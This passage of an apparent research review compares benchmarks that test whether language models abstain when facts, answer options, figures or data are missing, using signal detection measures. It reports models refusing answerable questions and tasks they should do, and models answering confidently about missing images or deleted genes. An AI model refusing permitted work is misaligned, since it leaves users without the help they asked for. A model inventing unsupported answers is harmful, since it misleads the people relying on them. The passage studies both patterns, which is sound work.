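Madhusudhan and colleagues also varied the instructions. The standard version only showed the option to abstain, a second encouraged models to decline when uncertain by describing the harm a wrong answer could do, and a third applied the same kind of pressure more strongly. The next table shows the effect on the music questions. They report correct answers, correct abstentions and the overall share of abstentions. The share of answerable questions on which a model declined can be calculated from those figures.

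| Model and instruction | Declined, unanswerable (%) | Declined, answerable (%) | Correct, answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, standard | 32.8 | 7.8 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, encouraged | 50.8 | 17.2 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, extreme | 62.2 | about 31 | 38.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, standard | 27.3 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, encouraged | 65.1 | 40.9 | 24.0 |

A few extra sentences in the prompt nearly doubled GPT-4 Turbo's rejection rate and more than doubled Mixtral's. Both models also declined far more of the answerable questions. Some of these extra abstentions were sensible, because the models knew little about Carnatic music. Under the extreme instruction, GPT-4 Turbo declined about 23 more of every hundred answerable questions, but its correct answers fell by fewer than ten per hundred, so the rest of the new abstentions replaced wrong answers.

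Whether the trade is worth it depends on the penalty *k* for a wrong answer. Take a hundred answerable and a hundred unanswerable questions. Moving from the standard to the extreme instruction spares GPT-4 Turbo about 43 wrong answers and costs it about 10 correct ones. The stronger instruction is better whenever

43*k* > 10,

that is, whenever a wrong answer costs more than about a quarter of what a correct one earns. For a scientific database the penalty is surely higher than that.

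Instructions also affect how often more recent models abstain. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested them on questions from two medical datasets, MedQA and AfriMed-QA, some intact and others modified to have no valid option. With a baseline prompt that explicitly allowed abstention, the models picked an invalid answer about 70% of the time on average. A safety-oriented prompt that encouraged them to abstain when uncertain reduced this to 48% on both datasets. Every model improved, and most lost very little accuracy on the intact questions, although a few overcorrected.

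So the safety prompt removed a little under a third of the false commitments. Claude Opus 4.7 remained the most prone to them under that prompt, which is surprising because an older model from the same developer led SciCUEval. This is a reason not to treat readiness to abstain as a fixed trait of a company's models. DeepSeek-R1's rate of false commitments fell by 24 points on one dataset and 26 on the other, the largest drop among models that did not overcorrect.

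These medical tests concern missing options, however, and SciCUEval mostly concerns missing documents or rows. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of instructions in that setting. It used RGB's questions, had GPT-4o-mini turn each question's documents into a knowledge graph, and compared several prompts for answering from the graph. With the graph software's default prompt, GPT-4o-mini rejected 12.66% of the questions whose documents lacked the answer. It rejected 42.66% with a prompt that told it to answer from the documents, ignore irrelevant material and reply with a set sentence if the information was insufficient. GPT-3.5 rejected 33% with the same prompt. These were the highest rates for either model.

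Amamou and colleagues attribute the gain to prompts that address whether the documents are credible and contain enough information, but their experiment can't show which part of the prompt caused it. RGB's original prompt also contains a set refusal sentence, but when Amamou and colleagues used it with the graphs, the models rejected fewer questions than they did with RGB's plain documents. Unlike RGB's prompt, the successful one told the models to rely on the documents, and a variant that also drew on the models' own knowledge did worse. Part of the gain may therefore come from discouraging answers from memory.

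Relying only on the documents can also lower accuracy when they contain errors. In a separate test with false facts planted in the documents, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 71% with RGB's standard set-up and 0% when it used the documents alone.

Even the best of these prompts left GPT-4o-mini answering more than half of the questions it should have declined. The experiments suggest that better instructions would raise many of SciCUEval's scores by tens of points, with the largest gains on text, but that most models would still answer a large share of the absence questions. This is a guess from other tests, because SciCUEval has only been run with one set of prompts.

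Scores lowered by the test's format can still reflect a real problem. Someone who uses a model to fill a database wants bare values, and might well write "give your answer directly without any other characters". If the model then supplies a number wherever a value is missing, the database will be full of errors, even if the model would have abstained under a less restrictive prompt. The low scores are therefore good evidence about how models behave in that use, but much weaker evidence about whether they can notice that a fact is missing.

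### How graders recognise a refusal

The rejection rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Wen and colleagues list five kinds of wording in their survey: saying that the model cannot assist, disputing the question, giving several views without choosing, answering cautiously with a disclaimer, and declining for lack of knowledge or certainty. SciCUEval's expected sentence declines for lack of knowledge or certainty, but the most natural reply to a question about a missing row, "The table has no entry for this ID", is closer to disputing the question.

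A grader can check for abstention by requiring a fixed sentence, searching for telltale phrases or asking another language model to judge, and each method makes different mistakes. Suppose a model is asked how many sites the crystal mp-768851 has, and the crystal's row is missing from the material it was given. The verdicts below are worked out from the grading rules, not measured.

| Reply | Exact sentence | Search for "cannot answer" | Lenient model judge |
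|---|---|---|---|
| The expected sentence, word for word | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| "The table has no row for mp-768851." | Answer | Answer | Refusal |
| "N/A" | Answer | Answer | Probably refusal |
| "24, though I can't find this ID in the table." | Answer | Answer | Probably refusal |
| "I cannot answer from this table, but it is probably 24." | Answer | Refusal | Probably refusal |

Counting a refusal only when it matches an exact sentence is easy and requires no interpretation, but it misses every refusal that is worded differently. In RGB, the best rejection rate in Chinese was about five times as high with a model judge as with exact matching. Exact matching is fairest when the prompt supplies the sentence, but even then it tests whether the model follows instructions as well as whether it abstains.

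Searching for a longer list of phrases catches more refusals but also miscounts some answers as refusals. A search for "insufficien" would find both "insufficient information" and "adrenal insufficiency", which is a valid answer to a question about a graph of diseases. Replies that decline and then guess are especially hard to classify this way, because they contain both a refusal phrase and a number.

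A model judge handles varied wording better, but its instructions must settle how much doubt counts as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, instructs its judge to count expressions of high uncertainty and remarks about problems with the question. A direct answer also counts if it includes sufficient caveats. Under that rule, "24, though I can't find this ID in the table" would probably count as abstention. This is reasonable for a chatbot, whose user can read the caveat, but too lenient for a program that copies the 24 into a database and discards the rest.

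Multiple-choice tests such as Abstain-QA avoid the problem because the grader only has to read a label, but their scoring rules can create a different one. In one version, Madhusudhan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and counted every answer rated 3 or below as an abstention. With the encouraging instruction, this rule raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's abstention rate on the unanswerable music questions from 10.2% to 39.1%. But it also made the model abstain on about 46% of the answerable ones, so the increase doesn't show that the model could distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

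Yu and colleagues don't explain how they matched replies to their expected sentence. If the printed prompts are complete, they can't have required the exact words, because GPT-4o would have had to produce that sentence unprompted in 58% of the crystal cases, which no model would do. They must then have used a more lenient rule, and how they treated replies like "N/A" could matter a good deal, since a model trying to refuse "without any other characters" might well give one. Publishing the raw replies would take little effort and would let others mark them again under several rules.

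## How can a test tell noticing absence from refusing too often?

A high rejection rate can mean that a model notices missing facts, or only that it refuses often. A program that gave SciCUEval's expected refusal to every question, without reading the tables, would have a rejection rate of 100%, about twice that of the best model. To distinguish noticing missing facts from refusing too often, a test also needs to include questions whose answers are present and count how often the model abstains on them.

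### What the usual scores hide

Suppose a chemist asks 200 questions about a table and has deleted the relevant row for 100 of them. Researchers usually summarise the results with some of these scores:

- **Abstention recall** is the share of the unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. It is the same as the rejection rate, and the rest of the unanswerable questions are false commitments.
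- **The false abstention rate** is the share of the answerable questions on which the model abstains.
- **Abstention precision** is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions.

Here is how four imaginary models would score on the chemist's questions.

| Imaginary model | Recall | False abstention rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100% | 100% | 50% |
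| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Abstains once, correctly | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Notices most deleted rows | 80% | 10% | 89% |

The first model ranks highest on recall and the third on precision. Precision also depends on the share of questions that lack an answer. If the chemist had deleted the rows for only 5 questions in every 100, the fourth model would behave as before, but its precision would fall from 89% to about 30% because most of its abstentions would be mistakes. Precision is therefore not comparable between tests with different shares of questions that lack an answer.

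Another approach is to score questions in pairs. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail or tool, that means the agent should stop. An agent earns credit only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

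Paired scores don't reward a model for refusing everything, but they also don't show whether it refuses too often or too rarely. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, and the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, got 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs right. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and stopped on 65.4% of those it should have refused, while Claude completed 76.5% and stopped on 79.0%.

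### Sensitivity and answering bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to notice a missing fact from the tendency to abstain. It assumes that an observer receives some amount of evidence on each trial and reports a signal when that evidence passes a threshold. Here the signal is a missing fact, and the report is an abstention. Sensitivity is how far apart the evidence lies for absent and present facts, and answering bias is the level of the threshold. A model with a high threshold rarely abstains, whether or not the fact is there.

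The calculation uses a function called *z*, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It gives the number of standard deviations above or below the average at which that percentage of the curve lies to the left. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1, *z*(16%) is about −1 and *z*(2.3%) is about −2. Sensitivity, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is then

*d*′ = *z*(abstention rate when absent) − *z*(abstention rate when present).

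A model that abstains as often when the fact is present as when it is missing has a *d*′ of 0, whether it abstains on 5% of questions or 95%. If its threshold for abstaining is halfway between the two kinds of question, a model with a *d*′ of 1 sorts 69% of them correctly, and one with a *d*′ of 2 sorts 84% correctly.

The position of the threshold, called the criterion, is

*c* = −½ [*z*(abstention rate when absent) + *z*(abstention rate when present)].

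A positive *c* means the model leans towards answering. Suppose one model abstains on 84% of absent facts and 16% of present ones, and another abstains on 50% and 2.3%. Both have a *d*′ of 2, so they are equally good at telling absent facts from present ones. But a benchmark that reported only the rate of abstention on absent facts would score the first model much higher.

Two models can have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small models on a test of when to call a software tool. Averaged over the examples that needed a call and those that didn't, the models' accuracies were 65% and 64%. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The models distinguished the two kinds of example about equally well, so the first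 needed to call the tool more often and the second less often.

Dong and colleagues also note that when a benchmark only labels each question as one to act on or not, the criterion depends on that benchmark's mix of examples, so a value of 0.5 on one test doesn't mean the same as 0.5 on another. Values can safely be compared between models on the same test, or for one model under different prompts.

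On the music questions of Madhusudhan and colleagues, telling GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral to abstain made them more willing to do so, but not much better at picking the right questions. GPT-4 Turbo's *d*′ works out at 0.97 with both the standard prompt and the one that encouraged abstention, and at about 0.8 with the extreme one. Mixtral's rose only from 0.57 to 0.62 with encouragement.

Prompts can sometimes do more than that. Liu and colleagues added one of two clauses to the instructions for three of their agents. The mild clause allowed the agent to decline or ask a question if it couldn't complete the task correctly. The strong clause required it to check that the request was clear and consistent, that its tools could complete the task, and that the tools' results didn't contradict the request.

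| Model | Added clause | Abstained when it should act (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 18.8 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| | Mild | 29.1 | 1.79 | −0.34 |
| | Strong | 40.7 | 1.77 | −0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 7.6 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| | Mild | 14.5 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| | Strong | 9.5 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 5.4 | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| | Mild | 9.9 | 1.72 | 0.42 |
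| | Strong | 11.5 | 1.90 | 0.24 |

Claude's sensitivity barely changed, but the strong clause made it refuse two in five of the tasks it should have done. The other two models became more sensitive as well as more cautious. Unlike ordinary users, Liu and colleagues knew which problems the test contained when they wrote the strong clause, so they partly told the models what to look for.

Across the 17 models, without either clause, sensitivity (*d*′) ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models therefore differed in how well they recognised when to stop, as well as in how readily they acted. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same sensitivity, 1.78 and 1.73, but GPT-5.5 had a much stronger bias towards acting.

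### Arctic science questions with the right option removed

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied a paired design to scientific questions and recent models. Its benchmark, ArcticAbstain, dates from October 2026 and has 194 questions, each about one finding from a research paper on the Arctic. Language models did most of the construction. One extracted a paper's main finding, and another wrote a question about it. A third tried to work out the answer from the evidence without seeing the original answer, and a fourth compared the two. Models also wrote the distractors (wrong options), and a separate check kept only those that the paper contradicted.

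Each question has two versions. The first offers the correct answer, three distractors and the option "I abstain from answering". The second replaces the correct answer with a fourth distractor and keeps everything else, so abstaining is the only correct choice. Eight models answered both versions three times at a high reasoning setting, which produced 9,312 responses.

The next table gives the abstention rates. Wilcox and colleagues do not calculate *d*′, so the last column is a new calculation from their rates.

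| Model | Abstained, answer present (%) | Abstained, answer removed (%) | Rise (points) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 11.1 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 10.8 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 0.19 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.84 |
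| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | see below |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by 5.05 percentage points on average. The rise was statistically significant for only two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, after a correction for testing eight models at once. Models differed far more from one another, with abstention ranging from 0.0% to 63.0% when the correct answer was present.

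Most of the *d*′ values are very low. A model with a *d*′ of 0.3 and a threshold in the middle would sort about 56% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on half of the questions, at nearly the same rate whether or not the answer was among the options. It would have ranked second on a test that reported only rejection rates.

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol seems to be the exception, but its *d*′ of 0.84 depends on very few abstentions. In about 582 responses per condition, it abstained once with the answer present (0.2%) and twelve times with it missing (2.1%). ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained with the answer present, and *z*(0%) is minus infinity, so its *d*′ can't be calculated directly. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which analyses refusals of harmful requests, uses a standard correction for this problem,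 adding half a response to each count and one to each total. With that correction, Terra's *d*′ is about 1.0 and Sol's about 0.8. One more false abstention by each model would lower these to about 0.7 and 0.6. The two models may be more sensitive than the others, but a handful of responses is too few to establish that.

Refusing also raises the paper's summary scores. Wilcox and colleagues combine precision and recall into an F1 score (their harmonic mean), using an unusual version of recall that also penalises wrong answers when the right one was available. ChatGPT Astra has the highest F1 of the eight models, at 0.618. A program that always abstained would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving it a higher F1 of 0.667. Its overall accuracy would be 0.5, which is lower than Astra's 0.541 but higher than that of the other seven models, which reach at most 0.458.

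Precision has the opposite flaw, because a model that rarely abstains can still score perfectly. Terra abstained only about nine times, always when the answer was missing, so its precision was perfect even though it picked a wrong option on 98.5% of the questions with no correct option.

The low sensitivities don't show that these models would miss a deleted table row. The models received no passage, and the answer was missing from the options. To notice its absence, a model had to know the finding already or know enough to reject all four distractors. Many of the questions were too hard for the models. The published scores imply that Terra chose the right answer about 52% of the time when it was available, compared with 25% for guessing among the four substantive options.

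Ignorance is probably only part of the explanation. A model that knew a little over a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 52%. If it abstained whenever an answer it knew was missing, removing the answers would raise its abstention rate by more than 30 points. Terra's rose by 1.5 points. Some of Terra's correct choices may have come from ruling out weak distractors, which would make the 30-point estimate too high, but the gap is large.

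Astra made many false abstentions, but when the right answer was available and it chose to answer, it was right about nine times in ten, judging from the published scores. Some of the false abstentions were presumably on questions it would have got wrong. The benchmark counts these as mistakes because a valid option was there, but a scientist who prefers no answer to a wrong one might not.

The questions may also contain errors. No Arctic scientist reviewed any of them, and Wilcox and colleagues say they haven't measured how many errors remain. If a replacement distractor were defensible, a model that chose it would still be scored as making a false commitment.

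### How sensitive were the models on SciCUEval?

SciCUEval doesn't report false abstentions, but its other scores limit how common they could be. The context contains the answer to every identification question, so a model that abstained on one must have been marked wrong. Its false abstention rate therefore can't exceed 100% minus its identification accuracy, which sets a lower bound on *d*′.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, got 17.05% of the identification questions wrong and abstained on 49.10% of the absence questions. Even if every one of those errors was a refusal, its *d*′ was

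*z*(49.10%) − *z*(17.05%) ≈ −0.02 + 0.95 = 0.93.

The table below repeats this calculation for other models. The last column shows what *d*′ would be if a model had abstained on only 1% of the identification questions and its other errors had been wrong answers.

| Model | Highest possible false abstention rate (%) | Lowest possible *d*′ | *d*′ if the rate was 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.71 | 1.03 | 2.2 |
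| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.05 | 0.93 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 10.28 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.87 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28.62 | below 0 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.20 | below 0 | 0.8 |

The bounds show that the leaders, Claude and Qwen3-8B, were responding to whether the fact was there. They can't have been refusing at random, because a model that randomly declined half of all questions would get at least half of the identification questions wrong. The bound is useless for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout, since it doesn't establish that they responded to the fact's absence at all.

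The true values could be much higher than these lower bounds, and the order of the models could change. If Scout rarely refused when the fact was present, its sensitivity was far above GPT-4o's lower bound. Yu and colleagues could replace these ranges with exact figures by counting the refusals among the wrong answers they already have.

Calculating *d*′ separately for each sub-dataset is more informative. On the protein-interaction graph, Claude found 97.85% of the facts that were present and abstained on 75.32% of the absence questions, so its *d*′ was at least 2.7. DeepSeek-V3 has no useful lower bound overall, but its *d*′ was at least 0.9 on the table of crystals. Scout's was at least 0.7 on the same table, so blanket refusal can't fully explain its high rejection rate there.

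All of this assumes that the two sets of questions are comparable, which is plausible because deleting an entry was the only intended difference. But all eight table and graph sub-datasets have almost exactly half as many absence questions as identification questions, and Yu and colleagues don't say how they chose which questions to convert or whether the originals stayed in the benchmark. If they converted the harder half, the comparison would be skewed. Any absence question whose answer was still in the context would also make a model look less sensitive than it was.

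### Damaged passages and the reasons for refusing

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of mistake on questions that came with documents. They started with questions the documents answered, then damaged the question or the documents in one of six ways.

| Type of damage | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The passage mentions a baseball bat and an animal, and the question is about the weight of "the bat" |
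| Contradiction | One sentence puts revenue at $10 million and another at $12 million |
| Missing information | The question is about the chief executive, and the passage covers only the company's products |
| False premise | The question is why the Mars division failed, and the company has no such division |
| Wrong level of detail | The question is about the average salary of fifty employees, and the passage gives two salaries |
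| Non-factual question | The question is whether a company is a good investment, and the passage gives only its share price |

Each type of damage comes in three strengths. A competent model should still answer at the lowest strength, where the damage is slight, and refuse at the other two. The prompt contained an instruction to use only the passages and a refusal code for each type of damage, so models had a clear way to decline.

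Muhamed and colleagues used four language models to write the damaged versions and kept only those that passed a check by all four. That left 1,600 items with a single passage and 1,506 with ten passages each. One expert checked 180 items from each set and judged 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the ten-passage items valid.

The main score, refusal accuracy, is the share of cases in which a model both refuses and gives the right reason. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on single passages, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with ten passages, where DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%.

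These numbers understate how often models refused, because a model can detect a problem and still misidentify it. When GPT-4o correctly refused a single-passage question, it gave the right reason only 54.1% of the time. With ten passages, it refused 92.6% of all questions, yet its refusal accuracy was 39.9%. The wrong reason may not matter much to someone filling a database, since the field stays empty either way. It matters more to someone who wants to fix the problem, because resolving a contradiction between two papers takes different work from finding a missing measurement.

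Missing information was the easiest type of problem for models to identify. On single passages, they labeled it correctly in 76% to 98% of cases. GPT-4o scored highest, but it scored below 52% on every other type. Models also used the "missing information" label by default when something else was wrong, and it made up a quarter of all their responses. A model that gives most problems this label will do well on the items where it is correct.

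The false refusals change the picture of GPT-4o completely. On single passages it missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered. OpenAI's o4-mini missed 21.5% and wrongly refused 17.8%. By rejection rate GPT-4o wins easily, with 95.7% against 78.5%. Putting the published rates into the formula gives a *d*′ of about 1.4 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for o4-mini, so the model with the lower rejection rate was the better judge of when to refuse. (GPT-4o abstained on just 19.51% of SciCUEval's absence questions.)

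A passage in the paper's appendix conflicts with this. It says that GPT-4o refused 88.4% of the unanswerable questions, which would mean it missed 11.6% of them, not 4.3%. Elsewhere the paper gives 88.4% as GPT-4o's refusal rate over all questions, which fits the other numbers better. If GPT-4o did refuse only 88.4% of the unanswerable questions, its *d*′ would drop to about 0.9, and o4-mini would be further ahead.

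GPT-4o's false refusals are also less absurd than their rate makes them look, because every "answerable" question in the test is slightly damaged. The test included single-passage questions only if all the leading models had answered the undamaged versions correctly. GPT-4o was therefore reacting to real flaws, though the models checking the items considered them too small to prevent an answer. Adding undamaged questions to the test would show how often GPT-4o refuses when nothing is wrong.

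When given a single passage, models that answered fewer of the questions they should have refused tended to refuse more of the questions they should have answered, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates. Differences in the models' thresholds for refusing would produce this pattern. With ten passages, some models erred heavily towards answering. Amazon's Nova Premier, for example, answered 53.7% of the questions it should have refused. The ten-passage questions came from five fields, and models refused least accurately in science.

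## Do models also answer when papers, figures or data files are missing?

SciCUEval covers text, tables and lists of triples. Scientists also give models figures, large data files and lists that may be incomplete. Models give unsupported answers about these materials too, but how often depends heavily on what is missing and which replies the question allows.

### Papers

Wen, Howe and Wang ran an early test with written passages in 2024. They asked each question with its own passage, with no passage, with a passage from a different question, and with both passages together. Without the right passage, the correct reply was "Unanswerable", a response given in the prompt, unless the model already knew the answer.

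The next table shows how often two of the six models abstained on questions that the original passage answered.

| Question set | Model | Right passage (%) | No passage (%) | Unrelated passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (general knowledge) | GPT-4o | 5.1 | 40.0 | 100.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 3.7 | 40.8 | 99.2 |
| PubmedQA (biomedical, yes or no) | GPT-4o | 30.1 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 20.4 | 78.0 | 100.0 |
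| QASPER (language-processing papers) | GPT-4o | 41.1 | 97.5 | 94.3 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 15.0 | 88.8 | 81.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedical, yes or no) | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 45.7 | 0.0 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 0.0 |

On SQuAD 2.0 and PubmedQA, models abstained more often when given an irrelevant passage than when given none. The most extreme case was Flan-T5, a small model from Google. It answered every PubmedQA question when it had no abstract, but abstained on 91.5% of the answerable questions when it had the wrong abstract.

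Wen, Howe and Wang did not test why this happens. A likely reason is that a question with no passage looks like an ordinary quiz question, which models answer from memory, while an unrelated passage obviously doesn't match the question. The mere presence of unrelated text doesn't seem to make the GPT models cautious, because adding it to the right passage changed their abstention rates by less than seven points.

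The QASPER results fit this explanation. Many QASPER questions are about what "they" did in some paper, so even without a passage, it is clear that a document is missing. The unrelated passage came from another question in the same dataset, and a paragraph from a different language-processing paper might well seem to answer a question about which model "they" used. The paper's text says that unrelated passages raised abstention on QASPER much more than removing the passage did, but its table shows this for only one of the six models.

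Even so, GPT-3.5 sometimes answered questions that made no sense without the paper. For example, it replied "Yes" when it was given no passage and asked whether "they" separately evaluate their learned representations before passing them to a later stage of the system.

On BioASQ, the models never abstained when given an unrelated passage. They mostly answered "no", and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 33.0%. The models may have treated the lack of support in the passage as evidence against the claim. But PubmedQA also has yes-or-no questions, and all six models abstained on more than 90% of the answerable ones when given an unrelated passage. Wen, Howe and Wang don't explain the difference. Their prompt also asked for only "Yes" or "No" on such questions, and when they removed that instruction, Flan-T5 and Llama 2 abstained on yes-or-no questions much more often.

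These models are now outdated, but their results help explain SciCUEval's. GPT-4o abstained on at least 94% of the answerable questions in three of these four sets when it had the wrong passage, but on only 0.3% of SciCUEval's text questions. In the four sets, the prompt gave it a word for abstaining, and the wrong passage was usually unrelated to the question. SciCUEval's printed prompt asked for option labels only, and its distractors were the passages most similar to the deleted one.

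### Figures

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and giving the prompts to two models. The correct reply was that there was no image. The reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning on.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on a very similar task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed important content from some training requests, such as the image a question was about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which covers many kinds of unanswerable question. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. So the 9% figure shows that a developer can largely fix one obvious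 kind of missing input, but not that GPT-5 had become good at abstaining in general.

In practice, a figure is more likely to be partly illegible than missing. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) built SciFigBench, a benchmark of 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from 187 papers, and tested eight vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. They used software to locate the text in each figure, then blurred a single label heavily enough to make it unreadable. Human annotators confirmed each choice.

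In 228 figures, the blurred label could not be worked out from the rest of the image, so the correct response was to say that it was unreadable. The question gave no hint that the label was blurred. When "Academic Funding" was blurred in one chart, GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appears nowhere in the figure.

One column of the next table shows how often each model expressed any uncertainty about the blurred label. The other two give scores on questions about intact figures, from 0 (the model made something up or accepted a false premise) to 1 (it pointed out the problem).

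| Model | Admitted uncertainty about blurred label (%) | Asked for information the figure lacks | Asked about an element that doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 15 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 7 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 7 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
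| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer for 96% of the blurred labels. These overlap with the 8% for which it admitted the label was obscured, because a reply such as "the label is obscured but appears to be X" counts as both an admission and an answer. Across all models, only 5% to 14% of the specific answers were right.

A poor ability to read figures doesn't explain the difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. GPT-5.2 described intact figures slightly better, scoring 91.6 out of 100 against Gemini's 90.2. Gemini wasn't refusing everything either, since it correctly answered 81.0% of ordinary questions about intact figures. GPT-5.2 mentioned the blurring in 23% of its free descriptions of the figures, compared with 8% of its answers to direct questions about the blurred label.

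The models did far better when a question asked for something the figure had never contained, such as the statistical significance of a difference between two bars, than when it asked about blurred labels. But Oamen and colleagues told the models to say clearly if something was not in the figure only in the prompt for the first type of question. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the prompt and how much from the type of question.

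The last column shows that the instruction alone is not enough. The questions in that column came with the same prompt but referred to something as if it were in the figure, such as "the benchmark line" in a chart that had none. Gemma scored 0.93 on questions that asked for missing information but 0.17 on questions that referred to a missing element as if it were there.

The two tests are too different to show that OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. A missing image is much easier to notice than a blurred label. OpenAI's result is also for GPT-5 with reasoning, while Oamen and colleagues don't list a reasoning setting for GPT-5.2.

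### Data files

An agent has to write code to find out what a data file contains. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents' answers come from such files. They used single-cell datasets, which record how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells, and 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on the findings of published single-cell studies.

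For each question, Zhang and Li chose a statistic that determines the answer, such as which candidate gene is most active in a certain type of cell compared with the others. They then made altered copies of the files and recalculated the statistic to check that each change had worked:

- In the **withdrawn** version, they removed the evidence, for example by deleting a gene or a group of patients. The agent should change its answer or report that the data can't settle the question.
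- In the **reversed** version, they made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes. The agent should choose the new option.
- In a control version, they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the samples. The answer should stay the same, and it did in 98% of the Claude runs.

The agents had no web access. Each one answered the question and separately judged whether the data supported its answer, so it could report a problem even though the questions had no option for declining. The first three agents in the table ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, the next two in OpenAI's Codex, and the last in Biomni, a system for biomedical research.

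| Agent | Correct with data (%) | Correct without data (%) | Reported missing support after withdrawal (%) | Credit for original answer after withdrawal (%) | Followed reversed data (%) | Evidence-grounded accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
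| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni with Sonnet 5 | 100 | not tested | 28 | 72 | 67 | 39 |

Evidence-grounded accuracy counts a correct answer only if the agent also changed its answer or reported missing support when the evidence was removed, and chose the new option when the evidence supported a different one. The three Claude Code agents were 83% accurate with only the question and some background, and having the data raised this by just 12 points, to 95%. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

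Haiku's lead on this measure is partly misleading, because any change of answer after the support is withdrawn counts as a success, even a switch to another unsupported option. Under a stricter version that requires the agent to report the missing support, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

One question asks which gene was used as a marker to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the answer is PECAM1. After Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the file, Opus 5.5 reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and then answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left". The agents gave the same answer in all 16 runs, and the benchmark marked all of them correct. The agent reported that the question could not be answered from the data in only three runs, all by Haiku.

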